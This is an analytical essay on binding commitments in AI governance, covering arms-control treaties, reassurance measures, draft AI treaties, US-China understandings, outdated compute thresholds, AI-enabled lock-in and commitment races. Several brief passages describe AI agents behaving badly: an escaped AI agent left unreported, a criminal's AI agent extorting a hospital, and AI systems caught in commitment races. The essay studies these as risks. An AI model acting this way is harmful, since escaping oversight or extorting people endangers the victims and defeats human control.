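*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent for a treaty on advanced AI may be START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons. START had detailed technical limits, elaborate verification, a 15-year term and a withdrawal clause much like the NPT's. Its last successor is no longer in force, nor are two other treaties between the same rivals, and several countries have recently left the convention that bans anti-personnel landmines.

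| Treaty | Term | How it ended or lost members |
|---|---|---|
| ABM, 1972, on missile defences | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF, 1987, on medium-range missiles | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |
| Landmine convention, 1997 | Unlimited | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left in 2025–26 |
| New START, 2010, on long-range nuclear weapons | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | It expired in February 2026 |

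The ABM treaty barred both superpowers from building nationwide defences against missiles. By 2001 the American government was more worried about missiles from states such as North Korea, which the treaty did not restrain, so it gave six months' notice and withdrew. Russia called this a mistake but signed another arms treaty with the United States five months after the notice. In 2018 Vladimir Putin unveiled weapons designed to get past missile defences and called them Russia's answer to the withdrawal. The president who ordered the withdrawal had left office nine years earlier, so the delayed response could hardly have deterred him.

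The INF treaty's ban on missiles had no end date, but its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and neither side could use inspections to settle the dispute. China's freedom to build such missiles gave the United States another reason to leave the treaty. Inspections for a permanent commitment need to be permanent too.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. They used the treaty's only extension in 2021, days before it would have expired. Russia suspended its participation two years later, alleging American non-compliance. As the treaty's end approached, President Trump promised "a better agreement" that would include China (Averre 2026, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*). In November 2026 he met Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen, and the three agreed only to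 hold a dialogue.

China has long argued that the United States and Russia should first make deep cuts, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. China has more than 600 warheads, while they have over 5,000 each. But the Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard to achieve*, so a treaty between only the United States and Russia would leave out a growing part of the danger. Unlike the NPT, which continues by default, New START was set to end unless governments agreed on something new, which favoured anyone content to have no limits.

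The landmine convention has a stricter exit rule. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. This gives members that fear a war a reason to leave early. After Russia, which never joined the convention, invaded Ukraine, five nearby countries decided that they might need mines and left while they were at peace. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave, and in 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention, although the text does not provide for suspension.

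In most of these cases, at least part of the new threat came from a country the treaty did not bind. A longer notice period would have delayed the exits without removing the reason for them. An AI agreement between the United States and China would face the same problem if a third country approached the frontier of AI capability.

### Promising not to use a lead

These treaties limited weapons, but rivals may also fear what a state will do with a lead it does not intend to give up. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether AI could give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way in every field of power indefinitely. They are not certain this is possible, since the United States would also have to be safe from retaliation. But a rival that believed it was possible might start a war to prevent it.

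They use "restraint" to mean that the United States would not threaten another country's survival even if it easily could. It could still keep its lead and use it to grow richer. They argue that restraint would benefit Americans as well as their adversaries, because a preventive war would be terrible for both. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war.

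Such a promise faces two obstacles. AI may make a country so much richer and stronger that a penalty which looks enormous today would matter little to it. The country's intentions may also change, either because a new president wants different things or because a restrained president changes after gaining power that nobody has ever had.

Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost that a state can take on to make its promise believable.

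| Kind of cost | When the state bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base |
| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping the promise | A deposit with a third party |

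Their model explains why sunk costs fail here. Suppose each side would lose 20 from a war now, and domination is worth 50 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would accept a loss of up to 20 to prevent the war, while an aggressive one would accept up to 70, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate later. Seeing the United States accept such a loss therefore doesn't reassure a rival. Installment costs have the same defect.

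A penalty for breaking the promise works if it is at least as large as the gain from breaking it, which is 50 here. Both kinds of government would then keep their word, and the rival would not need to know which kind it faced. But it's hard to find a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if those voters thought they had gained from it, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish anyone. Patell and Guest expect that breaking the promise would still do some damage to reputation, though probably not enough to match the gain.

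A country could reassure its rivals by leaving a deposit that it could lose if it attacked them, which would not depend on anyone's disapproval. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike money, the chips would stay useful while on deposit, so they could remain there indefinitely. Nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be. A country with overwhelming power might also take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than striking one of them.

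The penalty could also be automatic. For example, a mechanism might cut power to American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. Once a participant formally complained of serious non-performance, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. With data centres, a false alarm could be disastrous, but an override would also give an attacker a way around the mechanism.

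### Removing the option to dominate

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a measure that removes an option entirely. For example, the United States might build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, such as designing new weapons, or that refuse to use them even when their operator asks.

Developers cannot yet make a model refuse reliably. A rival would also have to verify that the known systems are safe and that no secret ones exist. Ruling out secret systems would probably involve monitoring computing power across the whole country. Even a well-behaved system could contribute to ordinary research that later produced a weapon, or help to build a successor without the guarantee. A system designed to pass its rules on to every later generation might prevent the latter, but it would also preserve any badly chosen rule.

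Weapons might be easier to limit than general AI. "Active shields" are weapons that would fire only after an attack. Both sides would have reason to deceive such a weapon about who had attacked, and it would reassure nobody if the rest of the arsenal had no such limits. A simpler rule might disable a missile that entered a rival's airspace. The missile would have to detect its own location, which is much easier than determining who started a war.

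### Why partial reassurance may be enough

A rival is hard to reassure fully if it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Real governments are probably less certain. In one version of the model, the rival attacks only if the chance of being dominated exceeds its loss from war divided by its loss from domination. If it would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it attacks when that chance is above 20%.

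In an example with invented percentages, a rival sees a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 60% chance that the United States would use it to dominate. Together these imply about a 25% chance of domination, which is enough to make the rival attack. Measures that cut the chance of the United States using its advantage to 45% would lower the overall risk to 19% and prevent the attack. Even with those measures, a rival certain that the United States would get the advantage would see a 45% chance of domination. A US promise not to use the advantage may also need to hold only until the rival catches up.

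Patell and Guest therefore propose combining several modest measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how their models should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could close the loopholes that let a president delay telling it about covert operations, and insist on being consulted before a first strike. The consultation requirement would need careful wording, because an AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. A 2014 bill on war powers, for example, covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces for more than a week. Regular diplomacy takes little effort, but it gives rivals repeated evidence about whether American intentions have changed.

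Some of these measures could backfire. Special rules for AI-designed weapons, for example, might persuade a rival that such weapons are close. Most of the measures are also American laws and policies that a later Congress or president could undo, so the problem of shifting intentions remains. The reassurance would probably weaken as AI improves, because rivals may become more certain that a decisive advantage is possible and that the United States will have it. Measures that once kept their fear below 20% may then no longer do so. Partial reassurance looks feasible as a way to gain time for stronger arrangements.

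### Draft treaties on AI

Researchers have published complete drafts of treaties that would limit AI development itself. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) models its withdrawal clause on those in arms control treaties. A member may leave on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty would take effect 60 days after only two countries had ratified it. It could therefore start quickly, but perhaps without a rival country whose absence would later lead members to withdraw.

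*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would be much harder to leave. It would last indefinitely and require 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing state would have to help the treaty's technical body and leading members certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. The remaining members could still take "protective actions" against it after withdrawal. The paper cites the Outer Space Treaty as a precedent for a year's notice, but says the certification goes beyond what its drafters could readily find in past treaties. They fear that one departure could start a race to superintelligence.

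This clause is meant to address the weakness that North Korea exploited. Under it, a state could leave its obligations only by also giving up the means to break them. The clause depends heavily on verification. The draft would limit the computing power used for training, and inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were used. If members already knew where the chips were, they could watch a departing state hand them over. The draft also restricts research, but those restrictions are harder to verify because a small team can make progress with little equipment.

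Certifying that a country *will be unable* to build something is a prediction. The United States and China would still have their engineers, their knowledge and any chip factories they had not dismantled. Leaving under this clause would mean giving up much of their AI industry, so the right to leave would be of little use to them. That makes the promise strong, but also gives the two most important countries a good reason not to sign. A trial period like the NPT's might make signing easier, provided the treaty did not lapse when the period ended and members could not spend it preparing to race.

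### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The talks between the two governments are far from producing such a treaty. At a summit in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither account contains a limit on training, chips or the release of models.

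Before the channel can carry warnings, each government would also have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share, as the analyst Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Without that agreement, a government that stayed silent about an escaped AI agent could say that the incident was not serious enough to share.

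Modest arrangements between rivals can last. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, the United States and Russia still carry out several nuclear risk-reduction measures negotiated during the Cold War, although New START has expired. On 11 September 2001, the United States used one of these measures, a direct link to Moscow, to reassure the Kremlin that American forces were not preparing to attack Russia. These measures survive partly because they require so little that neither side would gain much by dropping them.

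Trump and Xi reached a further understanding about military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, described it on television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from him: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The second version would let AI make many smaller decisions alone. China's official news agency reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

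VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. The understanding therefore has no published term, withdrawal clause or verification provisions, and either leader could drop it without notice. It might still help a little, because officers who want to keep people in charge can now cite what their leader said. But it does not address the fear that Patell and Guest describe, because a human could still order an attack that used an overwhelming lead in AI. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

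## When the wrong thing is bound, or the wrong people bind it

The understanding Trump and Xi reached on military AI may achieve little, because nothing binds either of them to it. But a binding commitment can also do harm if the rule is a mistake, if the people who entrenched it wanted to protect their own power, or if two parties have bound themselves to conflicting plans.

### Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment banned the making, selling and transporting of "intoxicating liquors" in the United States from January 1920. Its supporters wanted an amendment because a later Congress could repeal a statute by an ordinary vote. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, one of its main sponsors, said repeal was about as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

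The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level at first, then recovered to 60–70% over the next several years. Criminals supplied much of the alcohol, and the government lost most of its alcohol tax revenue. The country repealed the amendment in December 1933, nearly fourteen years after the ban began.

Entrenchment explains less of this delay than one might expect. In March 1932 the House of Representatives voted 227 to 187 against returning the question to the states. In December it voted 272 to 144 for repeal, six votes short of two thirds. So once most of the House wanted repeal, the amendment rules added about a year. They may have caused more delay before then, because people have little reason to campaign against a rule they think is permanent. Defenders of entrenchment can fairly reply that the amendment procedure worked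 in the end, and that most of the harm came from the ban itself.

Congress defined "intoxicating" in a statute, the Volstead Act, rather than in the Eighteenth Amendment itself. The act set the limit at 0.5% alcohol, which banned beer and wine that many people had expected to remain legal. In March 1933 Congress raised the limit for beer to 3.2% by an ordinary vote, and Americans could buy beer legally eight months before the amendment was repealed. This correction was easy because the limit was not in the Constitution, but it could not save a ban that most people no longer wanted.

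### Thresholds that go out of date

Several AI laws also use numerical thresholds, applying only to models whose training took more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. The two common thresholds are 10²⁵ (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and 10²⁶, which is ten times as many.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects |
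| 10²⁶ operations | California's SB 53 | The state legislature, by passing a new law |
| 10²⁶ operations | President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI | The Commerce Department, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| $100 million of computation | California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 | The state legislature |

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) uses the last of these to show how quickly a number in a statute can go out of date. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which made sense in the summer of 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of the time. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. That figure excludes research and failed experiments, but SB 1047 also counted only the computing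 power used for training. Amending the threshold would have taken a new bill and many months.

A threshold based on operations would have missed the model as well. DeepSeek reported that the model used 37 billion parameters to process each word fragment and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per fragment, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one.

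Better methods keep reducing the computation needed to train a model with a given ability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for language models this amount had halved about every eight months. At that rate it falls tenfold in 27 months, so a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train when California passed SB 53 in September 2025 would take 10²⁵ by the end of 2027. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a finished model work longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training total. Chips are getting cheaper, so a fixed computation threshold may also come to cover models that pose little danger.

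Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended these thresholds in 2024 as a first filter for deciding who has to run tests, not whether a model is dangerous. A developer knows roughly how many operations training will use before it starts, when there is no model to test yet. The count is also hard to dispute, which is what Schelling wanted from a trigger. These are good reasons to use a threshold, but they don't justify making it hard to change.

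European law treats the threshold as a presumption. The Commission can add a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. In California the threshold is part of the definition, so the law doesn't cover a model below it, however capable the model is. A state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

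### Fixing the duty and leaving the number open

Winter and Bullock propose that a statute impose the duties and let an agency define which models they cover. For example, the legislature could require developers of the most capable models to report test results, and the agency would update the definition of "most capable" as models change. This reduces drafting errors caused by guessing a numerical threshold years ahead.

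Letting an agency change the threshold also shifts power to unelected officials. Early versions of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the $100 million figure to reassure small companies that the law would never apply to them. A figure that an agency can change offers no such reassurance. Winter and Bullock would limit the agency's power and have elected officials supervise it.

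An agency can also, in effect, abolish a reporting duty by raising the threshold that triggers it. If the threshold were 10³⁰ operations, the duty would remain in the statute but apply to nobody. California's privacy agency took a milder step of this kind when it narrowed its rules on automated decisions. A legislature could guard against this by requiring a public review every six months and forbidding the agency to exempt any model as capable as those already covered. Enforcing that ban would require tests that compare models' capabilities. Those tests also go out of date, but officials can replace them without amending the law.

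Sometimes a binding rule imposes the wrong duty. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to control home copying of music but was soon made largely obsolete by the personal computer. They see a similar risk in the EU AI Act, which regulates models instead of the companies that make them. When someone modifies an existing model, it is often unclear whether the result is a new model with its own full set of duties. The Commission can change the threshold, but regulating companies instead would take new legislation.

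### Rulers who bind their successors

A rule's authors may also entrench it because it serves them. General Augusto Pinochet's regime wrote Chile's 1980 constitution partly to limit whoever governed next. Pinochet lost a referendum on his rule in 1988, and the coalition that had opposed him then won 22 of the 38 elected seats in the Senate. But the constitution provided for nine appointed senators. The outgoing regime and its allies had chosen them, and their votes allowed the right to block reforms. The appointed seats lasted until 2005. By then elected governments had been influencing the appointments for years, so the right had less to lose by giving up the seats.

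Pinochet's arrangement weakened because it relied on people who served fixed terms and then retired. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove this weakness. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They think that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

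It would first have to preserve those goals. Nobody can ask the people who wrote an old constitution about a case they never imagined, but an institution could store an AI that had learned their views in detail and consult it. Extra copies would protect the AI against damage. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of an error, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time and the majority of five about 0.001%.

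The institution would also need staff who kept to its goals. AI systems could do all the work, and in a difficult case the institution could restart an unaltered copy of the original system and consult it. Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. Many rebellions succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside, which an automated army loyal to the institution would not do.

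Finnveden and colleagues are making a claim about what is feasible. They are confident that information can be preserved, but they admit that nobody yet knows how to give AI reliable goals and that they cannot rule out every way those goals might drift. They also report an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, so ending deaths from aging might change politics less than it seems. Holden Karnofsky, who relied on the same idea in a series of essays, called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*.

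The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that rulers would not need complete control at the start. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Ten such periods, each twice as long as the last, would last 10,230 years. But if each period carried a 10% risk of losing power, the chance of surviving all ten would be only 35%, and it would keep falling with each further period. Permanent rule therefore requires the risk to shrink from one period to the next. MacAskill expects that it would, because better technology would bring better forecasts and fewer surprises.

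He also points out that two countries could align their military AI with a treaty, if each could verify the other's systems. The same technology could therefore make a dictatorship permanent or solve the enforcement problem that weakens treaties between rivals.

### If others will bind anyway

One response is to lock in as little as possible. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* compares the present to molten glass, which people can still shape. According to Stein's review, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, the book reasons that we should not impose our judgments on later generations because they will probably understand more than we do.

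The best reply is that people who refuse to bind the future leave it to others who will. MacAskill acknowledges that refusing to lock in one's values might seem reckless if a fascist regime could take over later, but he adds that a fascist could have the same worry about losing to communists or liberal democrats. Any group can therefore make this argument, including those that everyone else has most reason to fear, and if they all act on it, they will compete to entrench themselves first.

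Finnveden and colleagues suggest a narrower kind of binding, in which an institution resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This would protect the ability to change course and leave most policies open. Some of the argument over who writes the commitments would remain, because someone still has to decide who votes, and in a world with many AI systems that decision could determine everything else.

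In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after perhaps 20 years, or after a certain amount of computation, unless people renew them. The computation limit is meant for a period when AI speeds up events so much that 20 years is too long to wait. He thinks temporary arrangements are especially suitable for questions nobody can answer yet, such as what rights to give AI systems.

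His precedent is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, which took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But whoever is in power when an agreement expires decides what replaces it, so an expiry date protects better against the people who wrote the original terms than against those who will write the next ones.

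### Commitment races

Two parties may each make a commitment that would be sensible if the other had not made one too. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. The payoffs below are invented, and A's are listed first.

| | B gives way | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | (3, 3) | (1, 4) |
| A holds firm | (4, 1) | (−10, −10) |

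If A visibly removes its steering wheel, B can only choose between 1 and −10, so B gives way and A gets 4. B could have done the same to A, so each wants to commit first. If both commit before learning what the other has done, both lose 10. Daniel Kokotajlo described this in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). He worries that people may build AI systems that get caught in such races and commit too soon, with disastrous results.

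Suppose two sides race to commit first, each at a random moment during the same ten days, and news of a commitment takes half a day to arrive. A side that hears in time gives way. There is about a 10% chance that both commit before hearing, which is a disaster, and each side gets about 1.3 on average, far less than the 3 each would get if neither raced. But each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other races, a side gets about 1.3 by racing and only 1 by waiting. If the other waits, it gets 4 by racing instead of 3. So both race.

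Similarly, in the summer of 1914, promises and war plans left several governments little room to stop. Germany's plan tied mobilisation to an immediate attack on France through Belgium. On 1 August the Kaiser briefly believed that Britain might keep France out of the war, and asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that he could not improvise the deployment of a million men. Historians still disagree about how much such plans mattered, since some German leaders were willing to fight anyway.

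Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that consider only the future consequences of their choices. Such an agent gives way to a bully who has already committed, because resisting would be worse. An agent known to resist anyone who commits in order to exploit it would leave the bully with −10 instead of 4. But that policy is also a commitment, and two agents with different ideas of what counts as exploitation could still end up in conflict.

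A waiting period might help. If commitments took a day to become binding and two incompatible ones cancelled each other, the sides in the example would always hear of each other's commitments in time, and neither could win by committing first. But either side could then cancel a commitment it disliked by announcing an incompatible one, and somebody would have to enforce the waiting period.

### The power to threaten

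Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, count commitment and trust among seven factors that can lead groups of AI agents to fail. Agents that cannot make believable promises may miss agreements that would benefit them all. But Hammond and colleagues also warn of threats, extortion, and rigid or mistaken commitments. They suggest research on ways to keep humans involved and to limit the power to commit.

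Suppose a criminal's AI agent has broken into a hospital's computers and demands $1 million to leave the records alone. The hospital may doubt the threat, because wiping the records after a refusal would bring the criminal no money and more attention from the police. The hospital has much less reason for doubt if a program will automatically wipe the records at midnight unless the money arrives. The commitment devices that Chan proposed with other colleagues could therefore be used for extortion as well as trade.

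A threat can work without making disaster certain. Schelling used the word "brinkmanship" for deliberately creating a shared risk that neither side fully controls. In the game above, suppose A sets up a device that may cause a crash if B holds firm, and A gives way if no crash occurs. B then chooses between a certain payoff of 1 for giving way and a gamble between 4 and −10 for holding firm. B gives way if the chance of a crash is above 3 in 14, or about 21%. Such threats are easier to believe and to make than threats of certain destruction. But if B misjudges the risk or has also bound itself, the device may cause a crash.

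Limiting the power to commit would reduce these dangers but also some of the benefits. A better rule would allow commitments that restrain only the party making them and forbid those that harm someone who refuses a demand. That distinction is clear for the hospital, but one state may describe an automatic weapon as a defence while another describes the same weapon as a threat.

### Keeping options open

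In April 2026, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published *Radical Optionality: Governing Transformative AI Under Uncertainty* (LawAI announcement, 2026), an essay by Winter, the institute's director, and Bullock, a senior research fellow. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) contrasts the strategy with leaving regulation mostly to existing laws and industry, and with restricting frontier models until developers can prove them safe.

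Winter and Bullock make four assumptions in the essay: AI may bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, nobody knows what such AI will do or how best to govern it, its military uses will make some government oversight inevitable, and governments need years to prepare for that oversight. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They want companies to report safety information to government and the law to protect employees who disclose dangers. They also want more government testing of models, better security against theft, and much more hiring of experts.

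"Radical" refers to the proposed effort, which is to spend almost unlimited money and political capital on these measures because even a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would justify the expense. By that reasoning, a $1 billion programme with a 5% chance of helping is worthwhile if success would bring more than $20 billion of benefit. The argument is persuasive for money but less so for political capital, which is scarcer because a legislature that spends months on one bill has less time for others.

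They oppose a broad ban on state AI laws for the same reason they oppose early prescriptive rules. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would be unlikely to reverse a mistake.

Giving officials more capacity could tempt them to regulate too soon or to abuse that capacity. Winter and Bullock reply that information and expertise are hard to misuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They deliberately left out wider emergency powers, citing the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government used powers meant for wartime emergencies and foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

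The main objection to waiting is that options also disappear when nobody binds anything, for example when developers publish weights or companies come to depend on the absence of rules. As in the delegation model, waiting is a mistake if the power to write a rule is likely to disappear in the meantime. Winter and Bullock partly accept this objection, warning that if governments start preparing only when the danger is obvious, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. For example, an agency that takes three years to build will be ready two years late if the warning comes only one year ahead.

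But they give no trigger for moving from preparation to regulation, and they concede that people may disagree about when regulation has become necessary. Some readers could think the attack on Hugging Face, three months after the essay appeared, made it necessary, while others could see the attack as a reason to gather more information. Without an agreed trigger, those who would lose from a rule can keep asking for more study.

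Keeping options open also requires some binding commitments. Under Biden's executive order, the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The proposal was the kind of low-burden, flexible measure they recommend, but it depended on an order that the next president revoked on his first day in office.
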